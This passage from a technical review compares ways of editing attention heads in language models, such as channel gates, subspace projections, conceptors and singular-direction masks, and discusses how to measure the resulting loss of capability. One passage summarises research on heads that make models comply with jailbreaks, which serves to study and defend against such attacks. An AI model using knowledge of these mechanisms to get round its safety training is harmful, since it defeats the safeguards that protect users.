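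Later methods used the factors to teach a model new tasks. (IA)³, a fine-tuning method from 2022, learns one factor per channel for the keys, the values and the inner activations of the MLPs. Its factors on the values are a static channel gate on $z$, while its factors on the keys change the attention weights. LoFiT, from 2024, also learns scaling factors for the heads, but uses them only to select which heads to edit. It then restarts training and learns a vector to add to the output of each selected head, so the finished edit contains no gate.

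### Causal Head Gating

A gate that training leaves open is hard to interpret. The head may be essential to the task, or it may be irrelevant, so that nothing in training closed its gate. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) separates the two cases by fitting the gates more than once.

Soft gating can give every head in a model one gate between 0 and 1, which multiplies the head's output just before the output projection. The gates are first fitted to a task with no penalty. From that starting point they are fitted twice more, once with a weak pull towards 1 (giving $G^+$) and once with a weak pull towards 0 (giving $G^-$). If a head affects the task, the task loss outweighs the pull, and its gate ends up at about the same value both times. If a head has no effect, its gate moves in the direction of the pull each time.

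| Role of the head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score | Expected effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Low | Low | $1 - G^+$ | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+(1-G^-)$ | Little change |

A head with $G^+ = 0.9$ and $G^- = 0.1$, for example, scores 0.1 for facilitation, 0.1 for interference and 0.81 for irrelevance.

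Nam and colleagues applied this method to four Llama 3 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics, syntax and commonsense questions. To check the scores, they switched heads fully on or off in score order and measured the probability of the correct text. Switching off facilitating heads lowered this probability, switching off irrelevant heads barely changed it, and switching off interfering heads raised it until no interfering heads were left. This is good evidence that the method sorts heads correctly for a given task, but little evidence about intermediate gate values, because the check used only 0 and 1.

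A head's irrelevance score also applies to only one task. About 65% of heads scored at least 0.5 on commonsense questions, compared with 39% on mathematics. Closing the gates of all heads that are irrelevant to commonsense questions would therefore probably remove many that the model uses for mathematics.

The heads' roles also varied when Nam and colleagues repeated each fit with ten random seeds. In the instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter model, 72.8% of heads counted as facilitating for syntax in at least one run, but only 0.7% did in all ten. Roles were more consistent for mathematics, where the figures were 74.4% and 18.3%. The researchers conclude that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads that can each do the task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. So a learned set of gates is one of many solutions, and two sets that work equally well on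 the target task could have different side effects.

A second experiment comes closer to measuring side effects. There are two ways to ask a model for the plural of a word: show it examples of singular and plural pairs, or tell it what to do. Nam and colleagues fitted gates to make the 3-billion-parameter model fail with one kind of prompt and succeed with the other. They used five word tasks for fitting and tested on a sixth. The results for plurals, in percent correct, were:

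| Gates fitted to | Prompts with examples | Prompts with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No gates | 98 | 98 |
| Keep examples, lose instructions | 92 | 0 |
| Keep instructions, lose examples | 0 | 21 |

The gates removed the unwanted ability completely in both directions, but in the second they also removed most of the ability they were meant to keep. Across all six tasks, the model kept the intended ability in seven of twelve cases. These gates had an advantage over most edits because their training objective explicitly rewarded keeping the other ability. Whole-head gates may be too coarse when the two abilities share heads.

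### JoLA

Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, use gates to choose which heads to edit. Their method, JoLA, adapts a model to a new task from a few hundred examples. It edits each head output with

$$z' = (1 + g_m m) \odot z + g_a a$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The vector $m$ sets how much to scale each channel, $a$ is a vector to add, and $g_m$ and $g_a$ are two hard-concrete gates, each a single number per head. If $m$ is −0.5 for some channel and $g_m$ is 0.8, the edit multiplies that channel by 0.6.

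JoLA leaves a head unchanged when both of its gates are 0, whereas pruning deletes a head when its gate is 0. The expected-$L_0$ penalty in JoLA therefore limits the number of edits instead of the number of working heads. JoLA also trains the gates and the vectors together, while LoFiT selects heads by one criterion and then edits them in a different way.

The selection that Lai and colleagues call "dynamic" changes only during training. Afterwards, they set each gate to its expected value and ignore the gates close to zero. The finished edit is static and could be stored in $W_O$ and a bias.

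Training used 200 examples per dataset. The scores below are average accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. LoRA is a standard fine-tuning method that learns small changes to the weight matrices.

| Method | Commonsense | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.70 | 40.00 |
| LoRA | 66.58 | 42.07 |
| LoFiT | 56.19 | 27.76 |
| JoLA | 70.55 | 47.00 |

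The model was trained on MMLU-Pro questions, so the MMLU-Pro column is not evidence that JoLA preserves general knowledge. In the same column, LoFiT lowered the model's score by 12 points, even though it was training for that benchmark and changed only about 0.002% of the model's parameters. Lai and colleagues averaged each method over five hyperparameter settings, which lowers the scores of methods that need careful tuning, but the drop still shows that a tiny edit to attention heads can greatly reduce performance.

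JoLA's success is also weaker evidence for gating than it might appear, because adding a vector consistently helped more than scaling when Lai and colleagues tested the two separately. They suggest that scaling distorts activations by changing them uniformly. That explanation fits a whole-head gate better than their own method, where $m$ can scale each channel by a different factor.

### AUSteer

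AUSteer, a method by Feng and colleagues, multiplies selected channels by $1 + \gamma_i$. They select the channels using up to 1,000 pairs of a good and a bad text, such as a question followed by a right answer and the same question followed by a wrong one. For every channel, they count how often its value is higher on the good text. If it is higher in 90% of the pairs, $\gamma_i = 0.9\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is an overall strength, and if it is lower in 90% of them, $\gamma_i = -0.9\alpha$. They rank all channels by how consistent the difference is and edit at most 100 of them.

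The best values of $\alpha$ ranged from 8 to 100. For a channel with 90% consistency, $\alpha = 8$ gives a factor of 8.2 or −6.2, and $\alpha = 100$ gives 91 or −89. At the strengths Feng and colleagues used, every channel with a negative $\gamma_i$ changes sign. They describe the update as preserving the sign of the activation, but that holds only if $\gamma_i$ is above −1. AUSteer is a static gate, because the factor is the same for every input. They call it adaptive because the size of the change grows with the current activation.

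The case for working with channels comes from an experiment on LLaMA2-7B-Chat, whose heads have 128 channels each. Feng and colleagues steered head 7 of layer 27 and measured accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions. They compared their results with those of SADI, an earlier method that scales the activations of selected heads.

| Edit to head 7, layer 27 | BoolQ accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
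| None | 70.52 |
| Whole head, with SADI | 73.70 |
| Channel 84 alone | 74.53 |

Steering four helpful channels together did better still, and adding two harmful ones lowered the result. Two other heads showed the same mixture of helpful and harmful channels. These results suggest that a head's channels do different things, and that scaling them all together loses some of the benefit.

The advantage of channel 84 over the whole head is less certain. The researchers tried 32 channels in this head, and the 0.83-point gap would amount to about 27 of BoolQ's 3,270 test questions. They also show that steering channel 84 makes "yes" more likely and "no" less likely on a question whose correct answer is "yes". That example doesn't show whether the channel helps the model find the right answer or only makes it say "yes" more often.

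The full comparison covers three models and five benchmarks of commonsense and mathematics. It includes a version of AUSteer that edits heads and one that edits MLPs. The average accuracies were:

| Method | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Gemma2-9B-it | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 56.01 | 78.21 | 78.64 |
| SADI (whole heads) | 59.49 | 82.05 | 80.80 |
| AUSteer, heads | 59.64 | 82.83 | 83.21 |
| AUSteer, MLPs | 61.34 | 83.96 | 81.50 |

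Within attention heads, AUSteer beat SADI by 0.15, 0.78 and 2.41 points. SADI edited 2 to 64 whole heads, or at least 256 channels, so AUSteer reached similar or better accuracy while editing far fewer. AUSteer also reduced toxic text more on LLaMA2 (89.7 against 86.3) and Qwen3 (80.9 against 78.1), and the two methods were about equal on Gemma2.

Feng and colleagues ran several controls, but the figures match those for the MLP version of AUSteer, so they are only indirect evidence about heads. On Gemma2, average accuracy was 78.21% without editing, 79.08% with randomly chosen channels and 83.96% with the channels AUSteer selected, so the choice of channels accounts for most of the gain. Editing more channels lowered LLaMA2's score on COPA, a test of cause and effect, from 82.8% with fewer than 100 channels to 73.2% with 500 and 70.4% with 5,000. The unedited model scored 70.8%.

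An appendix compares amplifying useful channels with turning down unhelpful ones. Turning channels down is soft gating in the ordinary sense, and it uses factors between 0.05 and 0.99.

| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | BoolQ | COPA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 70.52 | 70.8 | 50.91 |
| Turn down unhelpful channels | 73.36 | 71.6 | 53.12 |
| Amplify useful channels | 75.57 | 82.8 | 53.28 |

Turning channels down helped on all three benchmarks, but on COPA it gave less than a tenth of the gain from amplification. The experiment turned down the channels that distinguished least between right and wrong answers. It didn't test turning down channels that cause an unwanted behaviour, which is the more common aim in safety work.

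Feng and colleagues steered for each of these benchmarks, selecting channels and strengths separately for each task. They do not report, in the main text or the appendices, how a model steered for one task performs on another. Human raters judged the fluency and diversity of the steered text only on the two open-ended tasks, which were also steering targets. Feng and colleagues also found that different tasks share very few of the selected channels. This is mildly encouraging, since an edit for one task will mostly avoid the channels selected for another. But a channel outside a task's top 100 can still matter to that task, and multiplying it by 90 could do harm.

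### Partial scaling, removal and reversal

Halving a head's output may not halve its contribution to an unwanted behaviour. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that make models comply with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. They multiplied the outputs of selected heads by 0.5, 1.5 or 2, and separately tried changing the heads' attention scores. Both had weak and inconsistent effects on compliance, even for heads whose complete removal had shown them to be important. Removing the top-ranked heads had a much larger effect.

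One possible reason is that later layers respond nonlinearly to a head's signal. If a later layer responds whenever the signal exceeds some threshold, half the signal may be enough. Other heads may also carry enough of the same signal to make up for a partial reduction. Gautam and colleagues didn't test these explanations, and their experiment covered only one behaviour.

Gautam and colleagues' finding is compatible with the AUSteer results because they used factors no higher than 2, while AUSteer's start at several times that. It is also compatible with Causal Head Gating, which validated its scores by switching heads fully on or off. Most of the evidence for soft gating therefore comes from edits that are not soft. A mild gate may well preserve a model's other abilities, but that is of little use if the target behaviour doesn't change either.

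*Head Pursuit* finds heads for a topic by measuring how much of each head's output it can reconstruct from the model's own vectors for words on that topic. It then multiplies the whole output of each selected head by −1, which changes the residual stream twice as much as deleting the head would.

The researchers selected heads for country names in Mistral-7B, which has about a thousand heads, and tested the model on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Reversing eight of the selected heads noticeably reduced performance on questions whose answer is a country. Performance on the other questions fell more slowly, and reversing random heads had no significant effect. The other questions are a valid but narrow test of side effects, and they show some damage. Part of that damage is unsurprising, because many of these questions still involve countries.

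The same edit made the model less toxic. Reversing 32 heads cut the number of toxic responses to 66% of the original on one set of prompts and 49% on another. Reversing random heads gave medians of 113% and 95%.

Kadir and colleagues check for side effects when choosing heads. Their gate multiplies the output of a whole head, or a single channel of that output, by $1-\beta$, and they use $\beta = 1$, which removes it entirely. They measure how much the removal lowers the log-probability of the correct domain name or IP address, subtract the average drop on three control tasks, such as simple arithmetic, and keep only heads for which the difference is positive. These heads can still affect other tasks, but they affect the target task more.

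Within those heads, Kadir and colleagues ranked channels by the effect of removing them and, separately, by how well their values predicted whether the prompt was a network lookup. The two rankings had the same top channel in only one of five models. In three models, the top channels were different channels of the same head, and in one they were in different heads. AUSteer uses the second kind of evidence. It selects channels that differ consistently between good and bad texts, so the channels it edits may not be the ones the model relies on most.

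## When are the two edits the same, and when do they differ?

A static gate and a subspace edit with $m = 0$ both multiply the head output by a fixed matrix:

$$z' = zM$$

For a gate, $M = \mathrm{diag}(g)$. For a subspace edit, $M = I-(1-s)UU^\top$. The difference lies in the entries off the diagonal, which are all zero for a gate. Projecting out the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) from the earlier toy head gives this block for channels 1 and 2:

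$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36\end{pmatrix}$$

The new channel 1 is 0.64 times the old channel 1 minus 0.48 times the old channel 2. For the output (5, 2.5, 1, −2) that comes to 3.2 − 1.2 = 2. A gate with a factor of 0.4 could also turn 5 into 2, but another input would need a different factor.

A subspace edit is a gate only when the subspace consists of whole channels. If $M$ is diagonal, then $UU^\top$ is diagonal too. Projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so each diagonal entry of $UU^\top$ equals its own square and must be 0 or 1. The channels with entry 1 make up the subspace. Projecting out the subspace sets those channels to zero, and rescaling it by $s$ multiplies them by $s$. In a whole-head gate, the subspace contains every channel and $M = sI$.

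Any other subspace edit is a gate on different axes. It is equivalent to rotating the head output so that the chosen directions become channels, multiplying those channels by $s$, and rotating back. An ordinary gate is limited to the channels as the model stores them, but it can scale each one by a different factor, whereas the basic subspace edit scales all the chosen directions by the same factor.

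### A target that every channel shares

Suppose a head has four channels. The direction $u = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ carries an unwanted behaviour, and the perpendicular direction $v = (0.5, -0.5, 0.5, -0.5)$ carries something useful. At some token, the head outputs $2u + 3v = (2.5, -0.5, 2.5, -0.5)$.

| Edit | Edited output | Amount of $u$ | Amount of $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.5, −0.5, 2.5, −0.5) | 2 | 3 |
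| Project out $u$ | (1.5, −1.5, 1.5, −1.5) | 0 | 3 |
| Whole-head gate of 0.5 | (1.25, −0.25, 1.25, −0.25) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Close channels 1 and 3 | (0, −0.5, 0, −0.5) | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Projecting out $u$ removes the target and leaves $v$ unchanged. The whole-head gate halves both. Closing channels 1 and 3, the two with the largest values, reverses the sign of the target and removes most of the useful signal.

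The channel gate does badly because $u$ and $v$ use all four channels equally and differ only in their signs. Any channel gate therefore multiplies both by the same number, the average of its four factors. If the factors are unequal, it can also turn some of each direction into the other. The gate (0.2, 1, 0.2, 1) removes the target from the current token's output and leaves exactly $v$, a third of the useful signal. But if the next token's output is $2u - 3v$, the same gate raises the amount of $u$ from 2 to 2.4. A static gate with no negative factors must close all four channels to remove $u$ from every possible output.

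This example favours projecting out in several ways that may not hold in real heads. If the target lies along one channel, say $u = (1, 0, 0, 0)$, closing channel 1 and projecting out $u$ are the same edit.

The useful feature may also overlap with the target. For example, the feature $f = 0.6u + 0.8v$ has length one. Projecting out $u$ leaves $0.8v$, which removes 36% of the feature's squared length and turns its direction by 37 degrees. A whole-head gate of 0.8 removes the same 36% but preserves the direction. If later layers depend more on a signal's direction than on its strength, the gate could do less harm, but it leaves the target at 80% of its original strength.

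Projecting out $u$ also requires an accurate estimate of it. If the estimated direction is off by 30 degrees towards $v$, projecting it out keeps a quarter of $u$, removes a quarter of $v$, and mixes some of each into the other. A whole-head gate needs no estimate of a direction, which is an advantage when an engineer has little data or when the head does nothing useful apart from the target behaviour.

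### Why an ordinary head has no preferred channels

In the example, channel gates caused trouble because $u$ did not line up with a channel. There is no particular reason why it should in an ordinary head, because the same head can have many different sets of channels.

Take any invertible matrix $R$ with 64 rows and 64 columns. Replace $W_V$ with $W_V R$ and $W_O$ with $R^{-1}W_O$. Every value vector $v_j$ becomes $v_jR$, and the head output, which is a weighted average of value vectors, becomes $zR$. The head then writes

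$$(zR)(R^{-1}W_O) = zW_O$$

which is what it wrote before. If there is a value bias, it also needs multiplying by $R$. As *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) points out, a head's behaviour therefore determines its two matrices only up to a choice of $R$. The attention weights don't change either.

In the four-channel example, let the columns of $R$ be $u$, $v$ and two further unit vectors perpendicular to both. The output $2u + 3v$ becomes (2, 3, 0, 0), and closing channel 1 now projects out $u$ exactly. The two copies of the model give the same answer to every prompt, but an edit that is a channel gate in one is not a channel gate in the other. The claim that channel 1 causes the bad behaviour therefore depends on how the model stores its weights as well as on what it computes.

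Projecting out has a similar weakness, because a general $R$ changes which directions are perpendicular. The table compares the results of applying the same recipe to the original model and to a rewritten copy. "Same" means that the edited models still produce the same outputs.

| Recipe | $R$ rescales each channel | $R$ is a rotation | Any invertible $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-head gate | Same | Same | Same |
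| Gate on numbered channels | Same | Differs | Differs |
| Project out the difference of class means | Differs | Same | Differs |
| LEACE | Same | Same | Same |

LEACE passes every test because its formula includes the covariance matrix, which changes along with the activations and cancels the effect of $R$. The whole-head gate passes because multiplying by a single number has the same effect whichever axes are used.

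*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) showed that rewriting of this kind can change which heads an engineer removes. Kim rescaled the matrices inside trained models, checked that the predictions stayed the same, and ranked the heads by the size of their gradients before and after. In the median of 66 tests on text classifiers, the two rankings shared only one of their top three heads. In one test, Kim mildly rescaled the value and output matrices of a model that detects paraphrases, then pruned the 15% of heads that ranked lowest. After pruning, the two previously equivalent copies differed in accuracy by 17.9 percentage points. Rankings based on the measured effect of removing each head agreed in all 66 tests.

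Kim's rescaling used one factor per head, so those experiments don't test channels directly. A theorem in the same paper is more relevant to channels. When a matrix is the product of two low-rank factors, deleting one coordinate between them can, under certain conditions, change the product by any amount above a fixed minimum, depending on how the matrix is factored. A head's $W_VW_O$ is such a product, so the head's function alone doesn't limit how much damage closing "channel 5" can do.

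The argument has some limits. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that when a group of heads shares one value matrix, all of them must use the same $R$. The group still has no preferred channels, but its heads cannot each have their own convenient axes. Also, a change of axes is exact in algebra, but *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) warns that rounding the new weights to limited precision can shift results slightly.

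Training may favour some axes even though the finished function doesn't. Common training algorithms adjust the step size for each stored weight separately, which could align features with single channels. In the AUSteer experiments, some channels of a head helped and others did harm, but this doesn't show whether such alignment happens, because some randomly chosen axes would also help more than others.

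*GaugeQuant* (2026) uses the freedom to choose $R$ to rotate each group's values so that the model is easier to compress. An engineer couldn't reuse a channel gate's factors from the original model on the rotated copy, but could reuse a subspace edit by rotating its directions in the same way.

### Models with gates built in

The argument fails for models that have a gate on every channel from the start. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu et al., 2025) trains models that multiply the head output by a sigmoid gate just before the output projection, with factors computed from the current token. Rewriting such a head's value and output matrices with $R$ makes its output $zR\,\mathrm{diag}(g)R^{-1}W_O$. If the gates vary freely, this equals the original $z\,\mathrm{diag}(g)W_O$ only when $R$ is diagonal. The choice of axes therefore affects what the model computes, except that the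 channels can still be rescaled, or reordered together with their gates. A built-in gate on the whole head doesn't have this effect, because it multiplies every channel by the same number, which commutes with $R$.

Qiu and colleagues trained both versions:

| Built-in gate | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 6.026 |
| One factor per channel, same for every input | 5.917 |
| One factor per head, computed from the input | 5.792 |
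| One factor per channel, computed from the input | 5.761 |

The whole-head version gave almost 90% as much improvement as the best gate. Making the gate conditional mattered more here than giving each channel its own factor.

Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, reports that production models now use this design and suggests why gates help. Attention weights sum to one, so an ordinary head has to output something even when no earlier token is relevant. Models usually put the spare attention on the first token. A gate lets the head output little or nothing instead, and some gates can also filter irrelevant content out of the value vectors.

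Wang separated these two benefits by training models of 10 to 350 million parameters. At the largest size, once the model had another way to suppress attention output, a gate that used only the length of each value vector reduced the loss by 0.0084, and one that also used direction reduced it by 0.0089. That difference is well within the uncertainty. At 50 million parameters the gap was larger, with reductions of 0.0030 and 0.0065 respectively. Rotating the value vectors doesn't change the length-based gate's result, so that gate can't single out a direction.

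These results come from models that adapted to their gates during training. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), image models trained with gates stopped using certain tokens as a place to put spare attention, but relied more on other tokens to spread shared information. The other layers can't adapt in this way when a gate is added to a finished model, so the gains in perplexity are weak evidence about the side effects of editing.

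### Soft projections

Some edits combine the two ideas by choosing new axes from data and then giving each axis its own factor. A conceptor does this with the matrix

$$K = C_t\,(C_t + \alpha^{-2}I)^{-1}$$

Here $C_t$ is the average of $z^\top z$ over text that shows the target concept, and $\alpha$ is a setting called the aperture. $K$ has the same principal directions as $C_t$. It multiplies the activations' component along each direction by $\lambda/(\lambda+\alpha^{-2})$, where $\lambda$ is the average squared size of that component. This factor is always below 1. To suppress a concept, one uses the complement $I-K$, which multiplies the component by $1/(1+\alpha^2\lambda)$.

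| $\lambda$, with $\alpha = 1$ | Factor under $K$ | Factor under $I-K$ |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The conceptor weakens strong directions a lot and faint ones a little, whereas projecting out would require a cut-off somewhere in this list. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (Postmus and Abreu, 2024) calls it a "soft projection", because its factors can lie between 0 and 1, while those of a projection matrix can only be 0 or 1. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes the factors as soft gating coefficients. Both descriptions are right, and the method shows that there is no sharp boundary between the two families of edits.

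The directions with the largest activations on target text may reflect grammar or sentence length rather than what distinguishes it from other text. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues addressed this by fitting each conceptor to both ends of a scale, such as positive and negative sentiment. In two Gemma models, the ten strongest directions of the pooled sentiment data captured at least 95% of the squared length of the difference between the two class means. Ten directions from either end alone captured about 10%.

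In the same experiments, the subspaces of different concepts overlapped. The overlap between sentiment and political leaning was about 0.19, so completely removing the ten sentiment directions would remove, on average, about 19% of the squared length of the ten political directions. For sentiment and depression, the overlap was about 0.34. Conceptor steering produced degenerate text in 13% of cases, compared with 58% for methods that add a vector. This is encouraging for soft projections, but the experiments edited the residual stream rather than attention heads, and they compared conceptor steering with adding vectors, not with gating or projecting out.

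A soft projection can also amplify every direction instead of weakening some. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, examined an edit that applies $I-K$ to the difference between an activation and the target's average, then doubles the result. With an aperture taken from earlier work, all 21 edits they fitted, for seven traits in three models, enlarged every direction by a factor of at least 1.66. This happened because $I-K$ weakened the directions too little to offset the doubling.

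Weakening a direction also leaves its information in the activations. Razdan and Balamurugan trained new linear classifiers on activations after the conceptor edit, and the classifiers detected the traits with 89.3% balanced accuracy, the same as before the edit. After LEACE, accuracy fell to 66.3%.

### Gates on singular directions

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad and colleagues gated directions derived from the model's weights. They applied SVD to the combined value-output matrix of every head in GPT-2 Small, including its biases, and multiplied each singular direction by a learned factor between 0 and 1. They did the same for the query-key matrices and the MLPs. Ignoring the biases, a mask on a head's value-output directions is an ordinary channel gate for a suitable choice of $R$. But the singular directions are the same for every $R$, so these gates don't depend on an arbitrary choice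 of $R$ as channel gates do.

The factors were trained to make the masked model reproduce the original model's predictions on one task, while an $L_1$ penalty pushed as many factors as possible towards zero. KL divergence measures how far the two sets of predictions differ, and is 0 when they are identical.

| Task | Directions masked | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
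| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater than | 95.2% | 0.23 | Not reported | 0.33 |
| Gender pronouns | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

Indirect-object prompts mention two people, say that one of them gave something to somebody, and stop before the recipient's name. The greater-than task asks for a number larger than a number in the prompt. The exact-match score of 0.33 on this task is poor for an attempt to reproduce the model's behaviour, but it doesn't mean that two thirds of the answers were wrong, because several numbers can be correct.

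The masked directions in the value-output matrices and MLPs did not disappear. Ahmad and colleagues filled them with activations from a corrupted prompt, a slightly altered version that calls for a different answer. For a direction with input $x$, corrupted input $x_c$ and factor $m_i$, the model used

$$m_i x + (1-m_i)\,x_c$$

A factor of 0 therefore means that the direction carries information from the wrong prompt. Later layers still receive roughly the usual kind of input, including everything the two prompts share, such as grammar and sentence structure. The result shows that about 9% of the directions carry most of what distinguishes one indirect-object prompt from another, but not that GPT-2 Small could do the task with the other 91% set to zero. In the query-key matrices, by contrast, masking a direction removed it.

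Ahmad and colleagues examined head 6 of layer 9, which earlier research had identified as a "name mover" that copies names to the end of the sentence. One of its singular directions separated names from action words, with average scores of 3.5 and −4.4. Another responded strongly to names, often more at their first mention than later. The strongest direction gave the first token of the text scores 20 to 25 times higher than other tokens. This is good evidence that a single head combines several computations. But all three are query-key directions, which affect which tokens the head attends to, so they don't show that its output $z$ splits into equally separate parts.

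In the pronoun task, Ahmad and colleagues found value-output directions that favoured "he" or "she". When they replaced the activity along these directions with the average for the opposite gender and amplified it strongly, by up to 20 times, nearly all predictions flipped. This suggests that the directions can control the prediction, although strong amplification was necessary.

None of these experiments tested general capability. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each mask to one narrow task, on one small model.

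### How much an edit changes on other text

The worked example compared edits at a single token. To compare them on a body of protected text, where the model ought to behave as before, one can calculate how much each edit changes what the head writes. The head normally writes $zW_O$, and after the edit it writes $zMW_O$, so the change is $z(I-M)W_O$. Its average squared length is

$$D = E\,\lVert z(I-M)W_O\rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}\!\left(C\,(I-M)\,W_OW_O^\top(I-M)^\top\right)$$

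where $C = E[z^\top z]$ holds the average product of every pair of channels on the protected text. This form is convenient because an engineer can compute $C$ once and then try many edits without running the model again. If a subspace edit uses a nonzero reference point, $z - m$ takes the place of $z$ in $C$.

For a single direction $u$, the formula reduces to

$$D = (1-s)^2\; E[(z\cdot u^\top)^2]\;\lVert uW_O\rVert^2$$

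The disturbance is small if the edit is mild, if the head's activations on the protected text have little component along the direction, or if the output projection barely transmits that component. For a whole-head gate with factor $g$, the disturbance is $(1-g)^2$ times the average squared length of the head's full output.

For the four-channel head, suppose that the amounts of $u$ and $v$ on protected text are uncorrelated, with average squares of 1 and 9, and that $W_O$ preserves lengths and angles.

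| Edit | $D$ |
|---|---|
| Project out $u$ | 1 |
| Rescale $u$ by 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Whole-head gate of 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Close channels 1 and 3 | 5 |

Rescaling $u$ by 0.5 and gating the whole head both halve the target, but gating disturbs protected text ten times as much because it also halves $v$.

The ranking can reverse if $W_O$ doesn't preserve angles. Suppose that $u$ and $v$ always occur in equal amounts on protected text, and that $W_O$ maps them to opposite vectors. Their contributions then cancel, so the head writes nothing on that text. A whole-head gate scales both contributions equally, so they still cancel and $D = 0$ at any setting, but projecting out $u$ leaves $v$'s contribution uncancelled. Applying the formula would reveal such cancellation, but how common it is in real heads is an empirical question.

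A small $D$ doesn't guarantee a small loss of capability. $D$ is an average, so a change of length 10 at one token in a thousand adds as much to it as a change of about 0.3 at every token, even though the single large change might ruin a crucial step in a calculation. $D$ also gives every direction in the residual stream equal weight, while later layers may respond strongly to some directions and ignore others. And when a model writes text, each token it produces becomes part of its input, so one changed token can alter the rest of the text.

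Razdan and Balamurugan found that even a small difference between two edits can change the generated text. They compared their full edit with a version that kept the averaging and doubling but left out the conceptor matrix. On held-out activations, the change from adding the matrix was only 0.1% to 7.8% as large as the shift from the rest of the edit, yet 285 of 480 pairs of generated texts differed. Average differences in coherence and trait strength were compatible with zero in all twelve combinations of model and trait. But 91% of the coherence scores were already at the maximum, which left little room to detect a difference, and they didn't test knowledge or reasoning.

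$D$ is therefore most useful for screening out edits before running compute-heavy tests. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) makes the same point about geometric constraints on edits in general. An edit can preserve an activation's length, or another chosen measurement of the activation, and still push an unrelated token across a decision boundary, so engineers have to measure ordinary question answering after the remaining layers have run.

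## How is damage to general capability measured?

Damage to general capability is usually measured as the drop in a model's score on a general capability test after the edit. The drop depends heavily on the strength of the edit, and a weak enough edit looks harmless on any test. For example, a gate of 0.99 on one head will hardly affect either the model's MMLU score or the unwanted behaviour. To compare a subspace edit with a gate, an engineer has to tune both to the same target effect and then compare the drops in score.

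### Matching the target effect

When a static gate or subspace edit multiplies the head output by a fixed matrix $M$, one dial can control the strength of either:

$$M_t = I - t\,(I-M)$$

At $t = 0$ the model is unedited, and at $t = 1$ the edit is at full strength. For projecting out a subspace, $t$ equals $1-s$. For a gate, each factor moves a fraction $t$ of the way from 1 to its final value. Values of $t$ above 1 extend the edit beyond full strength.

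For each edit, the engineer runs the model at several values of $t$ and records the target effect and the capability score each time. Plotting capability loss against target effect gives one curve per edit. The engineer then compares the losses on these curves at the chosen target effect. If no run produced exactly that effect, the engineer can interpolate between the two nearest runs.

The numbers in this table are invented. The target effect is the fall in an unwanted behaviour, and the loss is the fall in a benchmark score, both in percentage points.

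| Strength | Edit A: effect | Edit A: loss | Edit B: effect | Edit B: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 0.3 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Medium | 20 | 1.0 | 40 | 1.6 |
| High | 40 | 4.0 | 60 | 3.5 |
| Very high | 50 | 7.0 | 70 | 6.0 |

At medium strength, edit A seems safer, with a loss of 1.0 against 1.6 for edit B, but it also has half the effect on the unwanted behaviour. The ranking reverses when both edits have an effect of 40 points, where the loss is 4.0 for A and 1.6 for B. At 50 points, A has a loss of 7.0, compared with an interpolated loss of about 2.6 for B.

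The ratio of an edit's effect to its loss in general capability can change with the edit's strength. Edit A has a ratio of 33 at low strength and 10 at high strength, so comparing edits by this ratio can favor one that was tested at a weaker setting.

It's best to fix the target level in advance, choose the strengths on one set of prompts, and measure the results on another. Both edits should also get the same number of tuning attempts, because the rank of a subspace and the number of edited heads can be tuned too. If an edit can't reach the target level at any strength, that is also a result. The mild head scaling that Gautam and colleagues tried against jailbreaks, for instance, might never have qualified for a matched comparison.

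Measuring only the target effect can be misleading, because a model that writes nonsense can pass a test for toxicity or sycophancy. Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering* gives an example in which stronger steering pulled a response off topic. The unsteered response used both "he" and "she". At a steering factor of 5, the response turned to gender dynamics in nursing, and at 12, to getting more men into early education. A count of gendered pronouns alone could miss that drift, so only relevant, coherent answers should count as successes.

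### Controls

If projecting out a subspace lowers a model's MMLU score by two points, the removed directions may have carried knowledge, or any disturbance of that head may lower the score. Researchers can help distinguish these explanations by repeating the measurement with similar edits to arbitrary directions, channels or heads.

For a subspace edit, the usual control is a random subspace of the same rank. For a gate, the usual control is the same number of randomly chosen channels, with the original factors shuffled among them. If the random versions do as much damage as the original, the damage has little to do with the edit's target. Several random draws are needed because results vary between them. Each draw should be scored on the target behaviour as well as on general capability, because even a random direction can change the target behaviour, as it did in the sycophancy experiments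 by Genadi and colleagues.

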